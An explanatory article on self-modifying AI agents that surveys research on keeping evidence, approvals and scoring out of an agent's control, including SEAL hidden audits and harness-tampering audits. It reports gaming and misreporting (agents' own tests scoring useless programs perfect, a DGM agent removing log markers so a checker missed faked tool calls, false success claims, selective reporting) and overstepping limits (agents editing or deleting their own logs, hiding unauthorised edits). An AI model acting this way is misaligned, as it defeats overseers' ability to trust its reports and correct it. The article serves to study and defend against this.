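# Separating a self-modifying agent's evidence and audit records from its instructions

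## What is a self-modifying agent, and which records authorise its changes?

A self-modifying agent is an AI agent that changes the instructions, stored procedures, tools or program code that control its later behaviour. Most run on a large language model, the kind of text-predicting system behind a chatbot, and do multi-step work such as repairing software, operating websites or answering customers' requests. Engineers have mostly tuned these agents by hand, reading failed runs and then adjusting a prompt or a piece of code. Several research groups now let the agent do this itself.

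To tell a good change from a bad one, somebody has to compare records of how the old and new versions performed. That works as long as the records are accurate. An agent that writes the records or can alter them can make any change look good, even without meaning to.

### The model and its harness

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It cannot open a file, pay out money or remember yesterday's conversation. Ordinary software around the model does these things. Engineers call this software the harness, though some authors prefer "scaffold". *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as "a model plus a harness".

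On each turn, the harness builds a text from the task, the history so far and some stored files, and the model writes a continuation. The harness runs that continuation as a command and adds the result to the history. This loop often repeats dozens or hundreds of times. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) models the harness as two functions, one that determines what the model sees and one that determines what its output does in the world, so anyone who edits the harness can change both.

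Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent at a given time as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and Σ is the scaffold (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). Changing θ takes a training run. Changing Σ can take only an edit to a text file, which is faster, easier to undo, and something an agent with a file editor can do unaided. They distinguish both from the short-lived state of a task in progress. By their definition, an agent that revises its plan halfway through a job modifies itself only if it writes the new plan into a file it will load later.

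Much of Σ is plain text. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the harness starts every conversation by loading both instructions that people write and notes that Claude writes for itself from corrections and preferences. Claude treats both as "context, not enforced configuration". The agent's notes therefore reach the next session by the same route as the user's instructions. To block an action whatever the model decides, a developer has to use a hook, which is harness code that runs before the tool does.

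A skill is a stored, reusable procedure, in text or in code, that the agent loads for a certain kind of task. Some skills act on the outside world, but Ren and colleagues point out that others act on the agent's own configuration, for example by writing tools or tidying prompts. An agent that improves one of these skills is improving its ability to improve itself.

### One cycle of improvement

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple system that shows the whole cycle. Its initial harness was deliberately sparse, and the model could rewrite only one file, a set of short functions that each returned an instruction or a setting. One function returned an instruction to start by inspecting the workspace, and another held a limit on tool use that was initially switched off.

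First the model attempts a set of tasks. The harness saves a trace of each run, and an evaluator outside the model marks it pass or fail. The evaluation system then groups the failures by both what the evaluator finally rejected and the behaviour that led to the rejection, so two timeouts with different causes go in different groups. The same model, now acting as proposer, receives the grouped failures and drafts several small, distinct edits, each aimed at one recurring problem. With MiniMax M2.5, one such edit switched on the tool limit, so that after 50 tool messages a new instruction would tell the model that it seemed to be stuck in a loop and should take the smallest remaining step.

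Each edited harness then runs on the original tasks and on a held-out set, whose traces the proposer never receives. The gate, which accepts or rejects each edit, compares the number of passed tasks before and after. Δin is the change on the original set, and Δho is the change on the held-out set. The gate accepts an edit only if Δin ≥ 0, Δho ≥ 0 and at least one of them is above zero. It therefore rejects an edit that gains ten tasks on one set and loses one on the other, even though the total rises by nine. The system merges accepted edits into the next harness, logs the rejected ones, and starts the next round from that harness.

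MiniMax M2.5 passed 53.9% of attempts on a set of command-line tasks, up from 42.2%, and all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks improved on both sets. The held-out gains call for some caution because the gate used the held-out set to choose the edits, so it partly selected for improvement there. A third set that wasn't used to choose the edits would have made a stronger test.

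The weights and the evaluator stay fixed throughout this cycle, so a rise in the score can be evidence about the harness. Other designs let the agent change more. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a single frozen model rewrites its task harness and, one layer up, the procedure that does the rewriting, while a layer outside both stays frozen. A variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, goes further and merges worker and improver into one editable program, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the variant's experiments kept the evaluation and the choice of parent versions fixed. Even designs that let the agent edit the improvement procedure have tended not to let it edit the scoring.

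### Instructions, evidence and approvals

In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a rule in the agent's instruction file requires it to ask a person before paying out more than $100. The agent proposes raising that limit to $500. To support the proposal, it has made 40 trial runs, of which the first 31 were correct and the last 9 were wrong.

The rule about the limit is an instruction, meaning anything that the agent will later follow or execute. The stored accounts of the 40 runs are evidence records. Even if they are accurate, they don't authorise a change to the rule. A line stating that the $500 version of the rule may go into use would be an approval record, which would authorise the change but not show how the runs went. The audit log consists of the evidence and approval records, kept in time order so that a reviewer can go back over them. An instruction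 takes effect once the agent loads it, even if there is no evidence or approval record for it.

Even papers on careful systems use these terms loosely. In *Self-Harness*, the proposer attaches to each edit what Zhang and colleagues call an audit record, which states the failure the edit targets, the part of the harness it changes, its expected effect and its risks. This is a rationale written by the component proposing the edit. The system separately records the test results and the decision to accept or reject the edit, and those records justify it.

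An agent's self-report is also a poor substitute for the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the two across 5,851 real coding sessions in which the harness had logged each tool call as it happened. The agents' closing reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Summaries are supposed to leave things out, so this isn't evidence of dishonesty, but a reviewer who approves a change based on the summary sees little of what the agent did. Reports can also be wrong. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a research agent, governed only by its prompt, that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none could be verified. This is a very small sample, but the gap between claimed and verified success closed only once the system's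 architecture required each claim to be checked.

Instructions, evidence and approvals often share one folder that the agent can write to, largely because this is convenient. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, observe that keeping grading scripts, tests and logs in the agent's workspace makes its sealed environment simpler to set up. The logs are also useful to the agent. The paper reports that an optimiser given only scores hardly gets beyond the starting harness, while one that can search the raw traces of many runs finds the recurring faults. The agent therefore needs to read its history but has no comparable need to edit it, and a shared folder usually lets it do both.

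Developers sometimes ask the agent to keep the log. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) reproduces a standing instruction for a coding agent to record the work it completed, the decisions it made and the files it touched in each session. The research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) keeps its plans, its claims with their evidence and a timeline in its own directory, and a reviewer later checks them. These records are append-only, so new entries may be added but old ones may not be changed. Whether such a rule holds depends on what enforces it. In the same project, the instructions forbade the agent to read the directories of earlier runs, but no access control enforced this.

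Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, find the same looseness in agent storage generally. Many systems store a remembered event, a fact and an executable skill as the same sort of object, with only a tag to tell them apart. Of the 435 works they coded, 72 dealt with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action, and 160 dealt with how items may change over time. These counts are rough and depend on their own coding scheme. In a store of that kind, the difference between "this run paid out $500" and "pay out up to $500" may be only a label that the agent can edit.

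### What the agent must not control

Shah and Kathrotia propose a rule that the part of the harness that changes must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. Under this rule, the refund agent can still propose the $500 limit, but the record of the trial runs and the approval must come from somewhere the agent cannot write to.

One of their experiments shows why the rule is useful. An optimising model, working on a coding agent's harness, raised the number of turns the agent could take per task from 12 to 18. The success rate rose sharply on the development tasks, which the optimiser could study. On eight separate validation tasks it fell, and the running cost exceeded a preset cap, so the gate rejected the edit. Eight tasks are too few to settle whether 18 turns was a bad idea, but the edit would have been accepted on the optimiser's evidence alone.

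The agent can still take notes and write tests. Its notes can be the best lead to a fault. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system called HarnessCompass, in which the agent reports where its tools held it back and a verifier keeps only the complaints that the trace supports. The reports identified clumsy tools that did not show up in the record of passes and failures. Similarly, if the refund agent writes a test and its own new rule fails it, that is a good reason to drop the rule. But a change should not be accepted when the only grounds for it are the agent's own notes and passing tests. A person does not have to approve every step, since an automatic gate is enough if the agent cannot alter it. Auditors call the broader principle separation of duties. Sound records do not guarantee a sound change, because the refund trials could be recorded honestly but chosen badly.

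### Three ways to a clean file

Suppose the refund agent deletes its 9 failures. The record now shows 31 successes in 31 runs. If the runs were independent, a statistician could conclude with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 9%, although the full record has errors in 22.5% of runs. Because the failures came last, the remaining run numbers have no gap, and the file looks exactly like that of an agent that stopped after 31 runs. The change also removes human review of refunds between $100 and $500, so later mistakes in that range would go out unseen.

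Deliberate falsification is the obvious way to get such a file, and Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which commercial coding agents could alter or delete their own local logs. It is much harder to establish how often false records are deliberate. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), on the errors of AI research agents, cites a benchmark in which about 80% of the inspected cases contained fabricated or invalidated results. That figure combines fabricated results with results that were invalid for other reasons, and it doesn't show what the agents intended.

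Honest error can produce the same 31 lines. In 65.5 hours, two agents testing the equipment for *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) found more than a dozen cases where a signal of success referred to the wrong thing. For instance, one simulation exited normally after a fatal error in its input. Runs can also go missing. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) keeps the files of every attempted trial, including failed ones, because a benchmark's results can otherwise improve when software faults remove difficult runs. The refund agent's last 9 runs might have crashed the program that saves them, and the file would still show 31 out of 31.

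Selective record-keeping can also mislead, even when every line is true. *Beyond fabrication* describes a study called InnovationEval, in which agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Their transcripts show that they were aware of this, but they mentioned it only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the selection that the task did not allow was removed. The refund agent could do the same by calling its first 31 runs the evaluation and the rest exploratory.

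A reviewer who has only the file cannot tell which of these happened. Moving the log out of the agent's reach stops it from deleting entries, but a protected log will still store "exited normally" for a simulation that failed, so the materials project judges success from the artifact a run produces. Detecting selection requires a record of what the agent planned to do before it saw any results. The research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* has to commit its plans before the experiments that use them. If the refund agent's plan for 40 runs had been saved where the agent could not edit it, a reviewer could see that a file of 31 runs was missing 9, whatever the reason.

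## Can an agent's own tests show that its changes are improvements?

An agent's own tests can expose faults, but passing them is weak evidence of improvement. Suppose the refund agent misreads the shop's returns policy and writes the same mistake into both a rule and the test for that rule. The rule passes, and a reviewer with a complete, unaltered log of the test still might not know whether customers got the right refunds. The agent might also test only easy cases, or something that has little to do with refunds. All of this can happen without the agent altering the scoring code or intending to deceive anyone.

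In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how far the results of an agent's own tests can diverge from real performance. They had agents rewrite a game-playing program together with its tests, and kept a separate score that the agents never saw.

### Ten rounds with a hidden score

The experiment used seven language models and five Atari video games. The player in each game is an ordinary program that follows rules, such as moving the paddle towards the ball, and the model edits its code to try to improve it. Each run starts with a weak program and a set of tests, and lasts ten rounds. In each round the model reads the current program, the tests and their results, then submits new versions of the program and tests. In the unprotected condition, the new versions always replace the old ones.

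Guo and colleagues recorded a self-score and a real score. The self-score runs from 0 to 1 and is usually the share of the agent's tests that the program passes. The real score is the average number of points over 30 complete games, six on each of five hidden random seeds (a seed fixes the chance events in a game). The hidden games also behave differently in ways the agent cannot observe. For instance, the game may sometimes repeat the player's previous move.

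All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the final programs scored below random play. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, gave its Pong program a perfect 1.00, but the program lost every point of every game, for the lowest possible score of −21.0. Six of the 15 were Pong programs with that score. They were useless, but random play gets only −20.7, so the count of 15 makes the results look slightly worse than they were.

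A self-score of 1.00 means only that every test passed, and the altered conditions in the hidden games could have lowered some scores even with well-chosen tests. But a self-improving loop uses the self-score to decide which changes to keep, and here it barely tracked how well the programs played. On Pong, six programs lost every point, scoring −21.0. Only Gemini-3-Flash's program did better, scoring −16.2, but its self-score of 0.90 was lower than those of five of the other six.

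Some agents never found a program that played well, and others found one but made it worse with later edits. In one unprotected run of the brick-breaking game Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached a real score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its test pass rate stayed near 1.00 throughout.

Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to ruin strategies they had already found, while stronger models are more stable but still misjudge the hidden conditions, though this contrast is less clear in their own data. In a comparison of four models on Breakout, GPT-5.5 without protection finished 9.5 points below its peak. MiniMax-M2.7, which did far worse overall, finished 2.3 points below its peak of about 3.6. Both lost more than half of their best score. The stronger model's self-scores were also no more trustworthy, since GPT-5.5 gave itself 1.00 in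 all five games, including for a Seaquest program that scored zero.

The low scores don't mean that language models can't write good programs for these games. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, the blog post that introduced this way of improving programs, Weng (2026) gave real game scores and video replays to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4. Codex raised a Breakout program's score from 387 to 864, the maximum. At 387, the program returned the ball reliably, so it would have passed a test of whether the paddle met the ball. It took the score and the video to reveal that the ball was stuck in a loop that hit no new bricks. The two set-ups differ too much to compare their scores directly, but feedback from the game clearly helped.

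Tests written by someone else have the same problem if the agent can read them. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents worked from a written specification and visible tests that checked its features one at a time. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as real use would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. This gap was larger for smaller models and grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

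### SEAL: a hidden test at the gate

Guo and colleagues' remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). The agent keeps its tests and can use them to find bugs, but an audit now determines whether a change takes effect. In this experiment, the harness runs the audit on a fixed set of hidden games that are separate from both the agent's tests and the games used for the final real score. The audit uses ordinary scoring code rather than a second language model.

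One round goes as follows:

1. The agent submits a candidate program and candidate tests. The harness rejects them at once if they fail basic validity checks.
2. The harness runs the agent's tests and logs the self-score for later analysis.
3. The audit plays the current program, which gets an average score b, and the candidate, which gets c.
4. The harness computes an allowance δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|), where ρ is a fixed proportion and δ_min is a fixed minimum.
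5. If c ≥ b − δ, the candidate program and tests replace the current ones. Otherwise the harness keeps both of the old files.
6. The agent learns only whether the harness accepted or rejected its submission.

In an invented example, ρ is 0.1 and δ_min is 1. If the current program scores 20 on the audit, the allowance is 2, and the harness accepts any candidate that scores at least 18. Some allowance makes sense because scores vary by chance. But each accepted candidate becomes the next baseline, so the audit score could fall from 20 to 18, then to 16.2, then to about 14.6, without breaking the rule. SEAL therefore blocks a large drop in one step but doesn't require an accepted change to be an improvement.

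If a rejection restored only the program, tests that the agent had loosened would survive and make the next self-score meaningless. Telling the agent only whether a change was accepted or rejected keeps it from optimising for the audit score. Having the old files also helps the harness undo a rejected change. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, tested rollback on a simulated airline service agent. Restoring a saved prompt brought the agent's behaviour back to within its normal variation between runs. When the system had to generate an undo without the saved copy, all three attempts left the behaviour measurably different.

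### What the control conditions rule out

Guo and colleagues compared SEAL with five other arrangements on Breakout. The table gives the average real score over three runs, plus or minus half the difference between the best and worst scores. Random play scores 1.7, and the human reference score is 30.5.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 9.0 ± 5.2 |
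| Tests may only become stricter | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 4.5 ± 3.1 |
| Candidate must beat a trivial baseline | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 3.0 ± 2.2 |
| Agent's own tests decide, with rollback | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 6.8 ± 2.2 |
| SEAL | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| SEAL, with audit scores revealed | 8.3 ± 1.3 | 28.0 ± 1.4 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |

Allowing only stricter tests did not fix the problem of high self-scores, and four of the six models in the full comparison did worse under that rule than with no protection. This suggests that deleting or loosening tests they would fail is not the only way agents get high scores, since they can also write very strict tests of the wrong thing.

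The trivial-baseline condition requires the candidate to beat a very weak program, in case the tests check so little that any program would pass. Again, four of the six models did worse than with no protection. A candidate can easily beat a weak program and still be worse than the program it replaces.

SEAL also rolls back rejected changes, which alone could explain its advantage. To check this, another condition kept the rollback but used the agent's own tests, instead of the hidden audit, to decide which changes to keep. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.2 in this condition and 15.2 with SEAL. MiniMax-M2.7 averaged 12.8 and 13.5, with wide spreads around both, so the audit made no visible difference for that model.

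The last condition in the table ran the same audit but revealed its scores to the agent. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro showed the largest difference, averaging 12.7 with revealed scores and 35.1 with plain SEAL, although its runs under plain SEAL had a half-range of 26.0. Gemini scored almost the same in both conditions, and DeepSeek's mean and spread were identical. Guo and colleagues treat secrecy as an important part of SEAL, and it may be over many rounds, but three runs per cell are too few to tell.

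### How much of the gain comes from the audit?

SEAL beat the unprotected condition for all six models, but the evidence is stronger for some models than for others. For Gemini, the reported averages and spreads imply that every SEAL run scored at least 17 and every unprotected run at most 9. For GPT-5.5, they imply that the worst SEAL run scored no more than about 10 and the best unprotected run at least 10. The doubling of GPT-5.5's average from 7.4 to 15.2 is therefore only suggestive, and the higher average is still half the human score.

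The comparison in the table is also confounded because the conditions did not all get the same number of candidate programs, and more attempts could by themselves produce better scores. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison on Breakout, with four models and equal numbers of candidates. The average real score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with rollback based on the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. All three arrangements reached similar peaks, but the unprotected programs then lost 6.9 points on average, while the other two arrangements lost 0.5 and 0.4.

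This rules out extra attempts as the explanation, but it makes the hidden audit look less important. Agents achieved about four-fifths of the improvement with a gate that used their own tests and kept the old version. DeepSeek did very slightly better with its own tests than with SEAL. GPT-5.5 averaged 19.9 with its own tests here but 7.2 under the same kind of gate in the larger experiment, which is a reason to be careful about both figures. The safest reading is that comparing a new version with the old one before replacing it, and keeping the old version, prevents much of the damage. A hidden audit probably adds something, especially where the agent's tests are poor. For example, MiniMax's own tests rejected no candidates in the equal-attempts comparison.

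Outside Breakout, SEAL raised the average score in nine of twelve comparisons across three games, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in one. Some gains were large, such as DeepSeek's rise from 204 to 1,092 on Ms. Pac-Man. Others were negligible, such as GPT-5.5's rise from 779 to 801 on the same game, where the half-ranges were more than 300 and another table in the paper gives the unprotected score as 879. DeepSeek fell from 310 to 297 on Space Invaders. Two models stayed at −21 on Pong with or without SEAL because they never wrote a good program for the gate to protect. The comparison leaves out Seaquest, where the best unprotected program scored 110 against a human reference above 42,000.

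The audit can also score the worse program higher. In a longer DeepSeek run on Breakout, SEAL accepted two early candidates and rejected the next 19. The second accepted change raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then kept the worse program for the rest of the run. Any finite set of games can misrank two programs, and reusing the same set for every decision preserves its errors. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) sets out a stricter way to choose a successor, using fresh paired evaluations of the old and new versions and a separately justified allowance for the difference between test and deployment. Fresh evaluations require more testing, which matters less for Atari than for a test that takes days.

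Even an accurate hidden test may miss how others respond to a change. If the refund agent starts paying $500 without review, customers may begin to claim more often, and replaying old claims would not show this. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, studied this effect in simulated poker and other multi-agent games. They compared the updates that a quick test ranked best with those that did best once the other players had responded. In 51 of 90 cases, the two sets had no update in common. The agent did not control the quick test, so keeping a test independent of the agent is not enough to prevent this mistake.

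### Loops that mistake stagnation for progress

Companies also give agents open-ended goals, such as attracting customers. These don't produce a score within minutes, as a game does, and their results appear outside the agent's own files. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an agent that worked on a consumer web service for about six weeks and 61 cycles. The loop judged each cycle by whether it had produced a new analysis, and it accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Over the same period, visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. The agent's analyses identified this stagnation, but the loop counted those analyses as progress too.

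One anonymous case can't show what caused this, so Park and Choi built a controlled version. An agent edits a sign-up page to attract as many users as possible. A simulator calculates how many of a fixed group of users would sign up, based on the page's size, its number of steps, its amount of text and whether it has a clear sign-up button. The agent and simulator run on separate networks, and Park and Choi checked before every run that the agent could not reach the simulator. The starting page produced 33.3 sign-ups on average.

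One experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an agent's edit to a page. The first accepted the edit if the agent changed the page and explained why the change was an improvement. In the second, a stronger model, instructed to reject by default, judged the edit from the full files, the changes and its own previous verdicts. The third accepted the edit only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each method was run three times, with six cycles per run.

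| Who decides | Edits accepted per run, out of 6 | Accepted edits that brought no gain | Best page kept (sign-ups) | Final page (sign-ups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. The proportion of unhelpful edits was the same under all three arrangements, so the difference was in which edits took effect. The simulator gate accepts only edits that raise the simulator's count, so its error rate is zero by definition.

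In one run where the agent judged its own changes, later edits reversed some of the early gains. Removing two steps raised sign-ups from 33 to 47, a clearer page raised them to 95, and removing a verification step raised them to 104. The agent then added text about other users' experiences, an email box and a named testimonial. It described each addition as an improvement, but sign-ups fell to 91. The large early improvements were easy to recognise from the page, but it was not easy to tell from the page what effect the later edits had.

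The stronger judge wrongly accepted a styled header with a list of benefits, after which sign-ups fell by 23, and it rejected about 38% of the real improvements. For example, it rejected the removal of a verification step on the grounds that this would only attract unverified accounts. A real business might also reject this change, since the simulator counts sign-ups but doesn't measure whether they are worth having.

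The main weakness of the study is that Park and Choi chose how the simulator responds to a page, so the judge had to predict a formula it could not see. They reply that experiments on real websites also find that many changes experts consider plausible fail to help, and they claim only that the gap exists, not that its size would carry over. They also changed the definition of their main measure, which in the draft counted only accepted edits with exactly zero effect. By that definition, all three arrangements have an error rate of zero, because every unhelpful edit that the agent or judge accepted did harm. Including harmful edits is sensible, and they disclosed the change, but the study is still a pilot with one agent model and three runs per arrangement.

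In another variant, the agent saw only the accept or reject decision, as in SEAL, and not the sign-up numbers. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. In this pilot, the outside measurement seems to have helped mainly by keeping out bad edits, and the agent gained little from seeing the numbers.

A stronger judge is sometimes adequate. Park and Choi ran a second task with five requirements that anyone could check from the page, including an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge accepted no unproductive edits there, down from 44%. The agent itself again accepted every edit without checking it against the requirements, and half of those edits brought no gain. For the refund agent, a judge with access to the files could confirm that each payment over $100 has a receipt attached. It would need evidence from outside the agent's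 account, such as the returned goods or a later complaint, to find out whether the customer was owed the money.

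## Do self-improving agents alter the machinery that scores and records them?

Some self-improving agents do alter this machinery, but nobody has reliably measured how often, and it is seldom clear from the edits why the agent made them. An agent that rewrites its own program can change how that program logs its actions. A scorer that relies on the log may then give the wrong result, even if the agent never changed the scorer. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the self-editing coding agent mentioned earlier, produced a well-documented example.

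### A perfect score without a fix

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple agent that had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The language model inside it stayed the same throughout. The system keeps an archive of agents and adds to it as follows:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
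2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark run and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Weak agents stay in the archive, so a strong agent can later descend from one of them. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% over 80 iterations.

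In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result as plain text instead of calling the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever it actually called a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent's score was its average over three tasks, with a maximum of 2 points.

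Agent 96 scored 1.67 and had partly fixed the problem. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it still had the problem. Its code no longer wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checker could not detect the imitation.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code while the agents edited themselves. They found that this kind of gaming happened more often when the code was visible, but give no counts. Hiding the code didn't stop agent 114, because the hidden checker relied on a log that the agent's own code wrote. SEAL's hidden audit avoids this weakness by playing the games itself.

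A reviewer could easily have approved the edit. It replaced the markers with a neater, structured record of each tool call, and a comment in the code described it that way. The new record still included the tool's name, input and result, but in a format the checker didn't recognise. The code alone doesn't show whether the model had guessed how the check worked or just preferred the tidier format. A hash chain, which exposes later changes to old log entries, would not have caught the edit because it only affected how the agent wrote new entries.

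### Where an edit acts and what it breaks

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) examined published runs of five systems to find out how common such edits are. They call an edit "harness tampering" if it compromises how a system runs, scores, selects, records or passes on its versions. In their example, most of the edits in a large change are harmless, but two lines overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves it.

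They label each such edit in two ways. One label gives the part of the cycle where the edit acts:

- execution, which runs a version of the agent
- evaluation, which turns its output into a score
- selection, which decides which versions to keep
- recording, which stores versions, results and decisions
- propagation, which passes versions, records or memory on to later rounds

The other label names the obligation that the edit breaks. The table gives an invented breach of each by the refund agent.

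| Obligation | Invented breach |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity: a score supports the conclusion drawn from it | It counts a refund as correct whenever the payment goes through |
| Representational fidelity: a record matches what happened | It stores a failed trial as a success |
| Procedural integrity: a computation or decision follows its procedure | It accepts the $500 limit after 20 trials when the rule requires 40 |
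| Authorization and access: an action stays within its permissions | It reads the answers to the held-out cases |
| Protected artifacts: a protected file keeps its contents | It rewrites the file of test cases |
| Provenance: a result belongs to the right version and run | It credits the new version with a run of the old one |
| Completeness: every required item is present | It leaves the 9 failed trials out of the average |

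Agent 114's edit affected the recording machinery. It is less clear which obligation the agent broke, because it ignored an instruction about what it could change and also altered markers that the designers wanted to protect.

Both labels depend only on what changed in the code, so an edit can count as tampering even if it was accidental or didn't improve the agent's score.

### How accurate is the auditor?

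Real runs don't come with a list of which edits are tampering, so Wang and colleagues built a test set with known answers. They took recorded changes from three of the systems and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, insert between one and five pairs of edits into each. In every pair, one edit broke an obligation and the other appeared to do the same job in the same place without breaking one. Since Sol wrote both, an auditor couldn't do well just by recognising Sol's style.

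Wang and colleagues then tested eight language models as auditors on two tasks. In the easier one, the auditor judged whether given lines were tampering. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 90.4% accuracy against 49.6% for random guessing. In the harder task, the auditor had to find the tampered lines in a whole change. Sol found 86.7% of them but also flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits.

The audit of real runs used a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna. One pass through the harder test cost about $8 with Luna and $244 with Sol. Luna had found 74.9% of the tampered edits and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. The 90.4% figure therefore comes from a different model and an easier task than those in the audit of real runs.

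### What the auditor found in five systems

Luna flagged something in every system. The last column below shows the average number of findings per run for the final best agent, including those from its ancestors.

| System | What changes in each iteration | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | A fixed agent writes new agents | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable |
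| HyperAgents | Agents and the procedure that improves them | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | A coding agent's own code | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | Files and settings for a research task | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | A workflow of model calls | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues included ScientistOne as a borderline case because its agents directly change their task workspace and shared settings, although it doesn't evolve its own harness.

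In HyperAgents and the DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present after 80 to 100 iterations. If those findings are correct, selecting for benchmark scores did not remove them. AFlow's runs lasted at most 20 iterations, and several of its final agents had no findings. Run length may explain part of this difference, because a longer lineage has more chances to collect findings.

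### False alarms and missed edits

The percentages in the table are Luna's raw findings, with no correction for errors. One iteration can contain many edits, and each is another chance of a false alarm. If Luna flagged each harmless edit independently with probability 0.063, the chance of at least one false alarm among n harmless edits would be

1 − (1 − 0.063)ⁿ.

For ten harmless edits, this is about 48%. By the same formula, with no tampering, around 3 harmless edits per iteration would reproduce AFlow's rate, around 15 the DGM's, and around 29 ADAS's. The ranking of the systems could therefore partly reflect how much code each one changes per iteration.

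This calculation doesn't show that the findings are false. Errors on edits in the same file are unlikely to be independent. The harmless edits in the test set were also in sensitive places and resembled tampering, so an ordinary edit may be less likely to trigger a false alarm. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, which would make the published rates too low. But the test only counted false alarms on the planted edits, so it didn't measure Luna's error rate on the rest of the code. Wang and colleagues did inspect a sample of its findings by hand. I would still read "63.1% of DGM iterations" as the share that a person should look at, which is useful but a much weaker claim.

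The breakdown by type of tampering is even less reliable. Wang and colleagues report that 59% of the HyperAgents findings concerned evaluation and 30% of the DGM findings concerned recording. In the test, Luna identified the correct part of the cycle for only 40.2% of the planted edits, counting missed edits as wrong. Even among the edits it found, it was right only slightly more than half the time.

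### Does a finding mean the agent cheated?

The audit didn't look for a motive, although the word "tampering" suggests one. There is some evidence of deliberate concealment elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview reports that earlier versions took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden, including unauthorised edits, and tried to hide them. This happened in under 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, and the company saw no clear case in the final version.

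An auditor's finding in an agent's code doesn't mean that the agent's improvement was fake. The best agent that the DGM evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a different coding benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. It also kept its advantage when Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model. Faked log entries would not produce those gains, so the DGM seems to have become better at programming.

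An edit to the evaluator may be an improvement, such as a fix for a scoring bug. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes checking this by scoring the same frozen set of agents with both the old and new evaluators, and comparing the scores with independent results from a reference that the agent cannot alter. If the new evaluator accepts agents that the old one rejected, and the reference shows that they perform badly, the apparent gain came from the changed test.

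Selecting agents by score does not always make them game their tests more with each generation. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports on a lineage of agents selected by a numeric grade. On a separate task, writing faster code for graphics processors, the measured rate of gaming fell from 55% in the starting agent to 39% and then 32% in later ones. A rate of 32% is still high, and the experiment doesn't identify which changes caused the fall. Gaming a test is also a different behaviour from editing one's own harness.

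### Do failure records guide the changes?

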